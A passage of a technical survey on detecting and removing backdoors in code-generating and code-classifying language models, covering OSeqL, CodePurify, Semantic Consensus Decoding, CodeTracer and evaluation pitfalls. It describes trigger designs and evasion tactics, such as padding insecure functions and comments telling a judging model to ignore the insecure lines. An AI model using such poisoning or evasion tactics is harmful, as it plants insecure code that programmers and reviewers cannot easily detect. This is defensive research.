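2. Delete one line and classify the rest. Repeat this for every line.
3. Use an outlier test to find deletions that gave an unusual probability.
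4. Keep only the lines whose deletion changed the label, and pick the one that changed the probability most.
5. Ask a person to check whether that line is dead code. If no line qualifies, accept the input.

The simplest of the three outlier tests uses quartiles. Q1 and Q3 are the values that cut off the lowest and highest quarters of the probabilities, and an outlier is any probability below Q1 − 1.5(Q3 − Q1) or above Q3 + 1.5(Q3 − Q1). In one C function, the upper limit was about 0.0015. Only deleting the planted line, `int capacity = 5333;`, gave a higher probability. That line declares a variable that the function never uses.

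The researchers tested five models on defect detection and clone detection, using single lines of dead code as triggers. At the best settings, OSeqL identified the trigger line in 100% of triggered inputs on CodeBERT and PLBART. The paper also reports 100% for CodeT5, but that figure applies only to clone detection, and the best result for defect detection was 96.1%.

The evaluation was easier than it appears from these figures. Hussain and colleagues used only inputs for which adding the trigger had changed the model's label. Deleting the planted line restored the original function, so the label was certain to change back. OSeqL could fail only if the outlier test missed the line or another line had a larger effect.

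False alarms are a serious problem. On average, OSeqL flagged 55% of clean inputs in defect detection and 75% in clone detection. In defect detection, 39% of the false alarms flagged a lone curly brace, probably because deleting one breaks the program's syntax. Ignoring braces cut the false alarm rate on CodeBERT from 59% to 27% with the quartile test, but it made almost no difference in clone detection. If one function in 1,000 contained a trigger, a rate of 27% would mean about 270 false alarms for each real trigger, and a person would have to check them all.

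OSeqL also struggles with triggers spread over several lines, as most renamed variables are, because deleting one line leaves the rest of the trigger intact. In *CodePurify*, Mu, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested OSeqL against renamed identifiers and found that the attack success rate (ASR) after defence was still between 89% and 99%. For dead code it ranged from 10% to 76%, perhaps because some of those triggers had more than one line.

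### How CodePurify works

CodePurify handles both kinds of trigger by masking whole statements and every occurrence of a name:

1. Classify the function and record the model's confidence in its answer.
2. Mask each variable or function name in turn, everywhere it appears. Then mask each statement in turn, treating a multi-line `if` or loop as one statement and leaving reserved words such as `if` and `return` in place.
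3. After each masking, measure how much the confidence in the original answer changed.
4. Calculate the entropy of these changes. Low entropy means that one element accounts for most of the change, which suggests a trigger.
5. If the entropy is below a threshold, replace the element that caused the largest change. CodeBERT fills in the masked positions with tokens that fit the context.
6. Classify the new version and use that answer.

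Let c be the original confidence and cᵢ the confidence in the same answer after masking element i. The calculation is

Iᵢ = |c − cᵢ|

pᵢ = exp(Iᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Iⱼ)

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

For a model that writes code, such as a repair model, c is the average confidence over all the tokens in its original output.

Suppose a detector classifies two functions as "non-defective". One is sound, and the other has a flaw and a dead `if` statement that serves as a trigger.

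| Masked element | Triggered function: confidence | Change | Sound function: confidence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.97 | – | 0.70 | – |
| First variable | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Second variable | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Memory allocation | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| Return statement | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| `if` statement | 0.07 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.15 |

The entropy is 1.53 for the triggered function and 1.61 for the sound one, which is almost the maximum for five elements. With a threshold of 1.58, CodePurify accepts the sound function and replaces the contents of the triggered function's `if` statement. The detector's confidence in "non-defective" then falls to, say, 0.10, so it reports the function as defective.

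Mu and colleagues recommend a threshold of 0.1 when no clean code is available, but this can't work with the formula as printed. A function with only two elements has an entropy of at least 0.58, and this minimum rises with the number of elements, so every function with ten elements scores above 2.1, whether or not it contains a trigger. Their software presumably scales the scores differently. A company that builds its own version should set the threshold using clean functions, as Mu and colleagues did in their main tests, and compare functions with similar numbers of elements.

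### What CodePurify achieved

Mu and colleagues tested CodePurify on defect detection in C, clone detection in Java and program repair. They used three kinds of dead-code trigger and one renamed identifier, and poisoned 1% or 5% of the training data. The table gives the average ASR over the eight combinations of trigger and poisoning rate. Spectral signatures and activation clustering filtered the training data before retraining, while the other methods screened inputs.

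| Task and model | No defence | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | ONION | OSeqL | CodePurify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection, CodeBERT | 99.9% | 65.5% | 69.4% | 74.5% | 63.8% | 44.2% |
| Defect detection, CodeT5 | 99.1% | 69.4% | 84.6% | 64.2% | 74.8% | 4.3% |
| Clone detection, CodeBERT | 100% | 100% | 91.0% | 96.7% | 57.3% | 18.0% |
| Clone detection, CodeT5 | 100% | 100% | 80.7% | 95.6% | 57.3% | 16.9% |
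| Program repair, CodeBERT | 99.5% | 74.9% | 14.6% | 47.6% | – | 2.4% |
| Program repair, CodeT5 | 99.0% | 73.0% | 14.7% | 59.7% | – | 2.6% |

CodePurify had the lowest average in every row and did little harm to clean inputs. Accuracy fell by at most 1.5 points, and the BLEU score in program repair fell by about 0.15, while ONION lowered the BLEU score on CodeBERT from 83.3 to 47.8. The entropy check helps protect clean inputs, since skipping it and replacing an element in every input cut CodePurify's BLEU score by 25% on CodeBERT and 32% on CodeT5.

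The 4.3% for defect detection on CodeT5 looks too good, as EliBadCode's results did, because even a clean detector misses many flaws. CodePurify replaces whichever element affects the answer most, so it tends to reverse the answer even if that element isn't the trigger. Every triggered test function in this task was flawed, so any reversal counted as a success. As with EliBadCode, a company should also test functions without flaws.

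In 2026, Chen and colleagues tried CodePurify on natural backdoors. In defect detection, the attack success rate fell from 37.7% to 15.4% on CodeBERT and from 68.1% to 29.1% on UniXcoder. The benefit was smaller in code search. Without a trigger, the chosen snippets would rank about halfway down the results. Natural triggers lifted them to about the top 27%, and CodePurify moved them back only to between 33% and 38%.

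Some triggers should be harder for CodePurify to handle. It replaces only one element, whereas AFRAIDOOR can rename several variables in the same function. Ye and colleagues used rare coding styles as triggers, which involve no inserted line or name to replace. For example, if the trigger is a `while` loop where most programmers would write `for`, CodePurify leaves the word `while` in place. Mu and colleagues tested neither kind of trigger.

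### Comparing a request with its bare requirements

The trigger for a code generator can also be in the written request. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defends models that write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. A planted flaw is especially serious here because a manufacturer can't patch a finished chip.

The defence assumes that attackers prefer to hide triggers in words that don't affect what the circuit does. Changing a functional requirement, such as "8-bit", could make the circuit fail its tests, whereas adding "security" or "clean code" would not. The method works in three steps:

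1. A small language model reduces the request to its functional requirements. For example, "Provide a security 8-bit synchronous counter, the code should be clean" becomes "8-bit synchronous counter".
2. For each new token, the code generator scores every token in its vocabulary twice, once using the full request and once using the reduced one.
3. The method combines the two sets of scores. The more they differ, the less weight it gives to the full request.

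If f and k are the scores from the full and reduced requests, the combined score is

k + w(f − k), where w = exp(−βD)

D is the root mean square of the differences over the whole vocabulary, and β is 1.5 by default. When D is 0.1, w is 0.86, so the full request still has most of its effect. When D is 2, w is only 0.05.

The researchers tested three 7-billion-parameter models on two sets of Verilog problems. They had poisoned 5% of the training data, using a rare token, an ordinary sentence or the word "security" as the trigger. The target was a hidden register that copies the circuit's input without affecting the circuit's behaviour in tests. These are the average ASRs:

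| Defence | VerilogEval | ResBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.2% | 92.9% |
| ONION, removing five tokens | 60.3% | 11.9% |
| Translation into Chinese and back | 68.6% | 48.0% |
| Paraphrasing by GPT-5 | 23.9% | 13.3% |
| Semantic Consensus Decoding | 2.2% | 1.4% |

The paper's separate tests of β give 2.6% instead of 1.4% for ResBench at the same setting, which is still very low. Paraphrasing did worst against the word "security", probably because GPT-5 often replaced it with a synonym such as "secure". With Semantic Consensus Decoding, the models solved on average at least as large a share of problems at the first attempt as models trained on clean data.

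The paper also derives an upper limit on how far a trigger can push a token's score, about 0.25 at the default setting. The proof assumes that D is as large as the push, but D averages over the whole vocabulary, so a trigger that affects only one token barely changes it. With 32,000 tokens, raising one score by 10 gives a D of 0.056, and about 9.2 of that increase remains. The experiments are better evidence for the method than this limit is.

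An attacker who knows about Semantic Consensus Decoding could put the trigger in a functional requirement. Yang, Hu and colleagues tried an extreme countermeasure that increasingly ignored the written request and relied on the list of the circuit's inputs and outputs. At the default setting, this reduced the attack success rate to zero but also reduced the share of problems solved from 45.9% to 17.1%. The defence also wouldn't help against triggerless poisoning, because the model would favour the insecure code with both versions of the request.

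### Checking the reasoning before the code

Some systems use one model to write out the steps of a solution and another to turn those steps into code. An attacker can backdoor the first model so that its steps contain a subtle mistake, for example one operator in place of another. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *GUARD*, use two more language models to find and rewrite such steps:

1. DeepSeek-R1 checks whether the steps solve the problem and looks for unusual formatting or text that could be a trigger.
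2. If it flags them, the system finds the three most similar problems whose steps it did not flag.
3. GPT-3.5 writes new steps, with those three as examples.

In principle, a company could do this for every request, before the second model writes any code. The paper's threat model instead has the defender use GUARD to clean the training data. The table shows the ASR before and after:

| Test set | Poisoning rate | Before | After |
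|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval-CoT | 4% | 52.4% | 19.0% |
| HumanEval-CoT | 6% | 81.0% | 19.0% |
| OpenEval-CoT | 4% | 59.1% | 18.2% |
| OpenEval-CoT | 6% | 72.7% | 36.4% |

GUARD clearly weakened the attack, but with an ASR still at 18% to 36%, it is not reliable. The percentages match test sets of only 21 and 22 items, so 19.0% probably means four successes. The researchers tried only one attack, whose trigger puts part of the request in bold. Paraphrasing the request did equally well in the first row, but it lowered the quality of the reasoning steps more.

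### What screening costs

Filtering training data can take hours, but it adds no delay once the model is in use. Input screening adds work to every request. The table compares the methods, using times from different papers and computers:

| Method | Extra work per input | Time per input | What the model must return |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSeqL | One query per line | 3.5 s for defects, 6 s for clones | Label and probability |
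| CodePurify | One query per name and statement, plus one after a replacement | 0.21 s for defects, 0.23 s for clones, 0.82 s for repair | Confidence in a given answer |
| ONION | Scoring by a separate language model | 1.9 to 2.5 s | Nothing extra |
| Semantic Consensus Decoding | One reduction of the request and a second pass for each token | 50 to 200 ms for the reduction, about 1.5 s to write 512 tokens | Scores for the whole vocabulary |
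| GUARD, if used live | One check, plus a rewrite if needed | Not reported | Text |

Hussain and colleagues' test functions for defect detection averaged 55 lines, so screening one took about 55 extra queries. On a rented model that charges per query, this would raise the bill more than fiftyfold. Mu and colleagues measured shorter times for OSeqL, 0.45 seconds for defect detection and 1.07 seconds for clone detection, but CodePurify was still faster in their tests.

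Without a defence, the detector took 0.01 seconds per function. Checking 100,000 functions one after another would therefore take about 17 minutes, or nearly six hours with CodePurify. Sending the masked versions to the model in batches would shorten the CodePurify run. The added delay is acceptable for a nightly review of new code but could be too long for a check that runs as a programmer types.

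A hosted service may not return the information a screen needs. If a classifier returns only labels, a customer can still delete lines and see whether the label changes, but can't measure which deletion has the largest effect. CodePurify needs the model's confidence in one particular answer after each masking, which for a generator means the probability of every token in the original output. Semantic Consensus Decoding also needs control over which token the model writes next, so in practice only companies that run the model themselves and providers that build the method into their service can use it.

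### Checking the output whatever the trigger was

Static analysis and code review are as useful for a model's output as for its training code, because they can detect insecure code regardless of the trigger that produced it. They also work against triggerless poisoning, which input screens can't detect. They need only the finished code, so customers of a hosted assistant can use them too.

A classifier outputs only a label, but the company can still check the code itself. It can run a static analyser on functions that the classifier marked as safe and have people review the most security-sensitive ones. A trigger that fools the classifier has no special effect on an analyser built from hand-written rules or on a reviewer looking for missing checks.

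Ordinary tests are not enough to catch malicious code. The hidden register in the Verilog experiments passed every functional test, even though it could leak information from the finished chip. Yang, Hu and colleagues recommend that safety-critical hardware also undergo formal verification, which checks a design mathematically, and dedicated searches for malicious circuits. Software teams can combine tests with two different analysers and human review, since a single analyser can miss disguised vulnerabilities.

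The checks should cover the whole file after the model has edited it, because some new lines are unsafe only in combination with existing code. If an agent runs commands, the checks have to come before each one, because the agent could download and run an attacker's script before the finished code is reviewed.

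## Tracing an insecure suggestion back to its training data

Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant to finish a function that displays a web page, and the assistant suggests code that skips Flask's built-in protections. The programmer reports this to the company that fine-tuned the assistant. The company still has its fine-tuning corpus but kept no gradients or other records of how the model learned. It wants to know which files, if any, led the model to write this code.

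Gao and colleagues' CodeTracer, presented at the language-modelling conference COLM in 2026, searches the training corpus for files that show the same unsafe behaviour as the reported suggestion. It needs only the suggestion and the corpus, not the suspect model.

### Tracing with gradients

The more established approach estimates each training file's influence on the output. A gradient describes how a small change in each of the model's weights would change its loss on a piece of text. If learning from file d moves the weights in a direction that also makes output q more likely, d probably helped to teach q. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, give the standard formula:

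influence(d, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(d)

Here L is the loss, ∇ is its gradient, and H is a matrix describing how the training loss curves around the final weights.

The formula needs a gradient for every training file, and each gradient can have billions of entries, as Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *dattri-LLM*. At two bytes per entry, one gradient for a 7-billion-parameter model takes up 14 GB. The gradients for 80,000 files would take up more than a petabyte, so a company would have had good reason not to keep them.

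However, a company that has the final weights can recompute the gradients. This takes roughly as much computation as one more pass through the training data, which is usually feasible for a fine-tuner. Quinzan, Munir and colleagues (2026) computed influence scores on code models with 3 to 7 billion parameters without any stored training gradients in *Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions*, though they used the scores to spot suspicious prompts. Gradient methods are unavailable only to a company that doesn't hold the weights, perhaps because it fine-tuned the model through a hosted service. Methods that add up gradients over the course of training also need checkpoints saved along the way.

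A company without the weights could train a substitute model on the same data. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, found that this can work if the substitute has the same type of architecture as the original, but not if the architecture is a guess. A company that trains its own model can use Liu and colleagues' software to capture gradients during the ordinary training run and compress them to 64 × 64 numbers per layer. For a model with 200 such layers, the compressed gradients for 80,000 files would take up about 130 GB.

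Tracing can fail even when it uses gradients. Yu and colleagues taught models invented facts and checked whether each method could find the documents responsible. A popular method called TRAK found about 90% of them when each fact appeared in only one document, but fewer than 10% when each fact appeared in 50. This suggests that poison will be hard to trace, because attackers plant many examples that teach the same behavior.

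One cause is that the cross-entropy gradient for a token shrinks as the model becomes more confident, as in the DeCE comparison. At a probability of 0.99, only 1% of the gradient remains. Correcting for this and counting only the highest-scoring tokens in each document raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points. The CodeTracer paper doesn't compare its tool with TRAK or this corrected approach, so it is unclear which would work best on poisoned code.

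### How CodeTracer works

In the paper's example, a programmer has started a function called `show_add_user()`, with a comment asking for a secure way to process the template. The backdoored model imports jinja2 under the name `alias`, opens `add_user.html` and returns `alias.Template(f.read()).render()`. Apart from the new name, this is the same unsafe code as in the earlier Flask example. CodeTracer handles it as follows:

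1. A language model, GPT-4.1 in the main tests, turns the suggestion into a structured description. It names the problem as unsafe template rendering, reduces the code to `Template(untrusted_input).render()`, lists other ways to write the same thing, and picks out the lines responsible.
2. CodeTracer splits every training file into functions. UniXcoder turns the suspicious lines and each function into vectors, and CodeTracer measures how similar they are. It keeps the 500 files with the highest scores.
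3. The language model compares the description with each of the 500 files in turn and decides whether the file shows the same unsafe behaviour.
4. The company removes the matching files and retrains the model.

A file's score in the second step is the similarity of its best-matching function. Suppose a poisoned file has one function with a similarity of 0.9 and nine with 0.2. Its average is 0.27, so ranking by average similarity would put it below a harmless file whose functions all score 0.4, while ranking by best match puts the poisoned file first.

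The description matters most in the third step. A poisoned file that imports `Template` directly and never uses the name `alias` would still match one of the listed variants. A file that calls the safe `render_template()` should not match. Without the description, CodeTracer missed 31% to 51% of the poisoned files in the Flask example. When the researchers chose the 500 candidates by text similarity instead of with UniXcoder, it missed 40% to 95%.

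This last result seems to conflict with Yu and colleagues' finding that simple word matching beat most gradient methods. But each of their invented facts had its own distinctive words, whereas an attacker can disguise the telltale words in a poisoned file.

### Results with 20 poisoned files

The researchers tested CodeTracer on three vulnerabilities: the Flask example, disabled certificate checks, and accepting connections from any network. For each, they tried eight published attacks, with the same numbers of files as in their tests of other defences, usually 20 poisoned and 80,000 clean. They collected 100 insecure suggestions from the backdoored models to stand in for user reports, and averaged the results over ten runs. These are the results for the Flask example:

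| Attack | Poisoned files missed | Clean files flagged | ASR before | ASR after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code in plain view | 1% | 40 | 52% | 2% |
| Insecure code in comments | 1% | 26 | 35% | 0% |
| TrojanPuzzle | 3% | 52 | 17% | 0% |
| Disguised against static analysis | 1% | 32 | 72% | 2% |
| Disguised against GPT-4 | 1% | 36 | 65% | 1% |
| Disguised against ChatGPT | 0% | 47 | 57% | 0% |
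| BadCode | 1% | 51 | 50% | 1% |
| CodePoisoner | 3% | 43 | 62% | 1% |

The other two vulnerabilities gave similar results. In all 24 tests, CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files, and the ASR after retraining was 3% or less. With 8 million clean files and the same number of poisoned ones, it missed at most 2% in the Flask example.

Ten other tracing methods did much worse. Poison Forensics, which repeatedly clusters the training data and discards clusters that seem unrelated to the bad output, missed 17% to 89% of the poisoned files. In its best test, it missed only three or four of the 20 files, but the attack still succeeded 20% of the time after retraining. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) also reports weak results for Poison Forensics on unbalanced training data.

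CodeTracer took about 47 seconds and cost $0.33 per reported suggestion. That is less than a tenth of a cent for each of the 500 judgements, so the files were probably short. Yan and colleagues paid roughly half a cent each for longer reviews with GPT-5 mini. At that price, the 500 judgements would still cost only $2.50.

The limit of 500 candidates could be too low if an attacker planted more than 500 files. The researchers tested TrojanPuzzle with up to 2,240 poisoned files and report that accuracy stayed high. But a single search with 500 candidates could find at most 22% of 2,240 files, so the researchers must have raised the limit or combined the results of many reports. A company should do the same if most of its 500 candidates match.

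### Attackers who know about the tool

The researchers also tested CodeTracer against two attacks designed to evade it. The first padded the insecure function with unrelated code to make it look less like the reported suggestion, and CodeTracer missed 5% of the poisoned files. The second added comments telling the language model to ignore the insecure lines, and CodeTracer missed 2%.

The paper attributes the first result to CodeTracer scoring functions separately, so that surrounding code can't dilute the match. But the attack put the padding inside the insecure function itself, so this explanation doesn't fit. More padding might therefore work better. A defender could divide long functions into overlapping pieces and score each one, though the researchers didn't test this.

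### How many flagged files are innocent

The paper reports a false positive rate of 0.00, but this is weak evidence that any given match is correct. CodeTracer can flag at most 500 files per report, so the false positive rate for one report would be only about 0.6% even if the language model flagged every candidate.

The number of flagged files is more informative. In the tests with 20 poisoned files, CodeTracer also flagged between 25 and 72 clean ones, so only about 22% to 44% of the flagged files were poisoned. The paper counts every flagged file from the clean set as a mistake, even if an honest programmer wrote the same insecure code. It doesn't report how many of these files were insecure.

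This hardly matters for cleaning the corpus, since losing 72 of 80,000 files makes little difference. But a match doesn't prove that the file's author is an attacker.

In another test, the researchers planted four attacks at once but let only one cause the reported suggestion. CodeTracer missed at most 2% of the responsible files, again with a false positive rate of 0.00. They say this shows that it identifies the true source. But flagging all 60 files from the other three attacks would give a rate of only 0.075%, which also rounds to 0.00. The published figures therefore can't show whether CodeTracer told the attacks apart. (A company would want to remove all four anyway.)

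### Checking the report

CodeTracer can start only after someone notices and reports an insecure suggestion. Many programmers would miss the unsafe Flask call, or fix it without telling anyone.

A genuine report of an insecure suggestion doesn't prove that the training data was poisoned. Quinzan and colleagues cite a study in which roughly 40% of GitHub Copilot's suggestions in security-relevant situations had exploitable vulnerabilities. If a model learned a flaw from honest programmers, CodeTracer would probably flag their files. The researchers took their reports from backdoored models, so they didn't measure how often this would happen.

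Reports can also be false. An attacker could invent a suggestion that resembles a competitor's code, hoping the company will delete that code or blame its author. The CodeTracer paper recommends having a person review reports. The company should also ask for the full prompt and run it several times on the same version of the model. If the model writes the insecure code 17% of the time, as in the weakest attack in the table, 20 attempts have about a 98% chance of reproducing it at least once.

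### Searching a pretraining corpus

If the fine-tuning files don't explain the suggestion, the poison may have entered during pretraining. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (Gurioli, D'Ascenzo et al., 2026) describes a faster way to search a pretraining corpus. An encoder finds the 100 snippets most similar to the generated code, and a second step ranks them by how many short runs of characters they share with it.

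The search was tested on 100,000 snippets, half the time after some identifiers had been renamed. Each search scored 1 divided by the rank of the true source, so first place scored 100% and second place 50%. The average score was 89.6% when searching for 60 tokens of code but only 10.5% for seven tokens, and an insecure call can be that short. A company should therefore search for the whole suggested function, not only the dangerous line.

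This method looks for copied code, so it would probably miss poison that teaches the same behaviour in different words. Gurioli and colleagues also caution that a similar snippet doesn't prove the model learned the code from it. Retraining without the suspected files gives better evidence. To check whether the retraining itself caused the change, the company could train another model with the same number of randomly chosen files removed instead.

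### After finding the files

Someone should first read the flagged files. There would be about 45 to 90 of them in tests like those with 20 poisoned files. If the company has good provenance records, it can then trace the suspicious files to the repositories and accounts they came from. It should also check everything else those accounts contributed, including code that looks safe, because in some attacks the poisoned files have harmless counterparts that use the secure function.

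The flagged files may also share a phrase or coding pattern that acts as the trigger. Searching the corpus for it could reveal poisoned files from other accounts. Each new kind of insecure code can then be the starting point for another CodeTracer search, until nothing suspicious turns up.

This thoroughness matters because retraining on the remaining poison can restore the backdoor. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) manipulated 1% of the training data for image classifiers. The harmful effects remained even after they removed 80% of the manipulated images and retrained. *Potion* (2024) found that retraining without the known poison removed only 40.68% of the poison's effects, while its own unlearning method removed 93.72%. These results don't transfer directly to code generators, but they are consistent with the 20% ASR that remained after Poison Forensics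 missed a few files.

The company should retrain from a model that predates the poisoned data, since fine-tuning on clean data often leaves a backdoor in place. If retraining would take too long, a patch may help in the meantime. *Patcher* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) starts from one reported failure and measures how strongly each token in the prompt affects the bad response. It treats the most influential tokens as the trigger, then fine-tunes the model to refuse harmful requests whether or not the trigger is present. This requires the model's weights and some clean examples, but not the original training data.

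However, Patcher targets backdoors that make a chatbot answer harmful requests. To repair a coding assistant, the company would have to replace the refusals with secure code, and the paper doesn't test this. The method also wouldn't help against triggerless poisoning.

After the repair, the company should test the reported prompt, reworded versions of it, and similar prompts with and without the suspected trigger. It should also look for other vulnerabilities in case the attacker planted more than one. A few dozen secure answers wouldn't show that the backdoor is gone.

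Retraining doesn't fix code that programmers have already accepted. The company should warn its users as soon as it confirms the problem and give them a static-analysis rule that finds the insecure pattern in their projects.

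## Judging whether a defence works

Published results for the same defence can differ widely. CodeDetector's recall on dead-code triggers was 100% in one paper and close to zero in another, and BAIT looked much weaker when Microsoft's researchers chose the test models. A company relying on a filter, a repair or a supplier's audit therefore needs to check how the test was set up as well as the result.

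### A checklist

| Question | Good evidence | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Which models? | The same type as the company's own, and a similar size | Small classifiers only, when the company uses a code generator |
| Which tasks and languages? | The ones the company uses | One task in one language |
| Which triggers? | Several kinds, triggerless poisoning, and an attack designed to evade this defence | Fixed dead code only |
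| How much poison? | Numbers of samples, down to a few dozen | Percentages only, none below 1% |
| What does the defender know? | Nothing about the trigger, target or poisoning rate | Settings that depend on the true poisoning rate |
| What did the researchers measure? | Attack success rate (ASR) after defence, compared with a clean model, and any loss of normal performance | Recall or accuracy alone |
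| How did they choose the settings? | In advance, using other attacks | The best result from many settings |
| What does it cost? | Computing time, lost data and hours of human review | Computing time only |

The attacks used to test a defence also need checking, because an attack that barely works is easy to stop. Fendley and colleagues list six measures of an attack, including efficiency (its success relative to the amount of poisoned data) and persistence (how well it survives further training or a defence). They also found that some researchers use "stealthiness" to mean that the poison is hard to detect, while others mean that the attacker poisons only a small share of the data. A defence reported to stop stealthy attacks may therefore have been tested only on obvious triggers in a small share of the data.

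### Why recall can mislead

Researchers often report recall because they can measure it without retraining a model for every setting they try. But recall doesn't account for how many poisoned samples the attacker planted. A filter with 90% recall leaves 2 poisoned samples if the attacker planted 20, and 800 if the attacker planted 8,000. Triggers also differ in how many samples they need, so the same number of remaining samples can be harmless for one attack and enough for another to succeed.

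Le and colleagues used their 252 combinations of attack and filter settings to test how well two measures predict protection, meaning a low ASR after defence. The measures were recall and negative predictive value (NPV), the share of retained samples that are clean. The table shows the rank correlation between each measure and protection. A value of 1 would mean that the measure put all the combinations in the right order, and 0 that it was no help in ordering them.

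| Combinations compared | Recall | NPV |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.311 | 0.761 |
| 1% poison | 0.863 | 0.871 |
| 5% poison | −0.045 | 0.569 |
| 10% poison | 0.010 | 0.568 |

Le and colleagues recommend NPV as the better substitute for retraining. It does look better overall, but part of its lead comes from mixing poisoning rates. If ε is the poisoning rate, r the recall and q the share of the dataset that the filter removes, then

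NPV = 1 − ε(1 − r)/(1 − q)

Before any filtering, the negative predictive value (NPV), which is the share of kept samples that are clean, is 99% for a dataset with 1% poison and 90% for one with 10%. The attacks at 1% were also easier to stop on average, so NPV would have correlated somewhat with protection even if every filter had removed samples at random.

The formula also makes the results at 5% and 10% puzzling. When two filters remove the same number of samples from the same dataset, the one with the higher recall always has the higher NPV. The researchers removed either 10% or 15% of the data, so the two measures should rank filters similarly. Yet in the 5% and 10% results, recall was useless and NPV was moderately good. NPV's advantage should be confirmed on other data before anyone relies on it.

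A defence can have an NPV close to 100% and still leave a working backdoor. In the small test on Qwen2.5-Coder, NPV for the grammar-generated trigger was 99.9568% with either ten or 50 singular vectors, but the ASR was 100% with ten vectors and 50% with 50 vectors. At 1% poisoning, that NPV corresponds to a recall of about 96%. If Le and colleagues used the usual Python training set of some 250,000 functions, the defence missed roughly 100 poisoned functions, which could easily be enough to plant a backdoor.

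Both measures also require knowing which samples are poisoned, so a company can calculate them only for poison it planted itself. They can help rule out bad settings without retraining the model. The company should then retrain on the data from the promising settings and measure the ASR.

Some papers leave out this last step where it matters most. Yuan and colleagues tested DetBadCode, the extended version of KillBadCode, on defect-detection data poisoned with dead code written by a language model. Recall was 94.22%, which would leave about 13 of 219 poisoned functions in the data. They also list an ASR of 97.66%, but it isn't clear whether this was measured before or after filtering. If it was measured after, the defence failed. For two attacks designed to evade the filter, they report average recalls of 96.48% and 94.93% but no ASR.

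### Twenty poisoned files among 80,000

Rare poison distorts most of the usual scores. The next table uses the dataset from the CodeTracer experiments, with 20 poisoned files and 80,000 clean ones, and three imaginary filters:

| Filter | Recall | Share of clean files flagged | Share of flagged files that are clean | Accuracy | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 0% | 0% | – | 99.98% | 99.98% |
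| Catches 10 and flags 1% of clean files | 50% | 1% | 98.8% | 99.0% | 99.99% |
| Catches all 20 and flags 8.3% of clean files | 100% | 8.3% | 99.7% | 91.7% | 100% |

Accuracy is the share of all files that a filter classifies correctly, and the filter that flags nothing scores best on it. Gao and colleagues include accuracy among their measures for CodeTracer, but the numbers of poisoned files missed and clean files flagged are a better guide to whether the defence works.

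The filter in the last row flags 6,640 clean files as well as the 20 poisoned ones, so only 0.3% of the 6,660 flagged files are poisoned. The 8.3% false positive rate is the average that Sun and colleagues report for KillBadCode on four other datasets with 1% poison. Both that rate and the recall could be quite different on these files.

Whether this is a good result depends on what the company wants. If it only needs clean training data, the filter has removed all the poison and left 73,360 files. If it wants to find the attacker, someone has to read an average of 333 flagged files for each poisoned one. Reading all the flagged files at two minutes each would take 222 hours. For half of the flagged files to be poisoned, the filter could flag only 0.025% of all clean files.

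The same problem affects model scanners. If one model in 1,000 on a public site were poisoned, a scanner that caught it and had CodeScan's false positive rate of 7.41% would also flag 74 clean models.

Differing definitions can also make results hard to compare. Most papers use "false positive rate" for the share of clean samples that a filter flags. Le and colleagues use it for the share of flagged samples that are clean, which is usually called the false discovery rate. The filter in the last row has a rate of 8.3% under the first definition and 99.7% under the second. If 1% of the data is poisoned and a filter removes 10% of the data, the rate under Le and colleagues' definition is at least 90%, even if the filter catches every poisoned sample. Comparing two papers therefore requires checking which formula each one uses.

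### Public collections of poisoned models

Shared test models let teams compare their methods on the same backdoors. In *TrojanedCM*, Hussain, Rabin and Alipour (2023) describe a public collection of 72 code models, 45 poisoned and 27 clean. They fine-tuned nine pretrained models on clean data and on data with 2% to 5% of the samples poisoned.

| Task | Language | Clean models | Poisoned models | Trigger | ASR |
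|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | C and C++ | 9 | 18 | Renamed variable | 93–99% |
| | | | | Dead code | 43–87% |
| Clone detection | Java | 9 | 9 | Dead code | 97–100% |
| Writing code from a description | Java | 9 | 18 | The word "exit" in the request | 75–100% |

The collection includes the full weights, so it suits methods that inspect a model's internals. Hussain and colleagues searched the 45 defect and clone detectors for trojan signatures. The collection also includes software for poisoning other datasets, and this software may now be more useful than the models.

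The collection's models are a poor guide to current coding assistants. The largest has 770 million parameters, and the poisoned generators only add a line that makes the program exit. Some of the backdoors may also be too weak to count as backdoors. Two of the larger defect detectors gave the attacker's answer on only about 43% of inputs with dead code, and the collection includes no comparable figure for clean detectors. In other studies, clean detectors gave the attacker's answer on about 21% to 63% of triggered inputs, so a scanner that classifies these two models as clean may be correct.

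Other studies in the collection tend to use attacks that work well. Hussain and colleagues dropped one way of poisoning the classifiers because its success rate was far lower. For clone detection, they placed the trigger near the start of the second code method in each pair to make it more effective. A real attacker might have to use a less effective attack, and a weaker backdoor could be harder to find.

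Yan and colleagues tested CodeScan on a much more modern set of 117 generators. Training them took about 2,800 hours on an Nvidia H100 processor, which probably explains why so few teams build their own. Once the models are public, they will be the obvious choice for testing a scanner for Python code generators.

*BackdoorAgent* (2026) offers an agent benchmark that includes a coding task. The agent writes code, runs it and reacts to the result. The agent succeeds if the code passes its tests.

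A drawback of a public collection is that researchers can tune their methods to it. TrojAI, the US intelligence programme, reduced this risk by testing competing detectors on models it kept hidden. In their final report, Reese and colleagues say that a technique that works for images often fails for language and needs a lot of work to adapt. There doesn't seem to be a similar hidden test for code models, though one would be very useful.

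### Where tests are easier than real use

Most tests use far more poison than a careful attacker would, and their results may not hold for small numbers of samples. *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* tested detection methods against attacks that used only ten poisoned samples, and the methods could not reliably find any of the attacks. Those experiments were on models that look up code for a generator to use, but the same problem should affect any filter that needs a group of similar samples.

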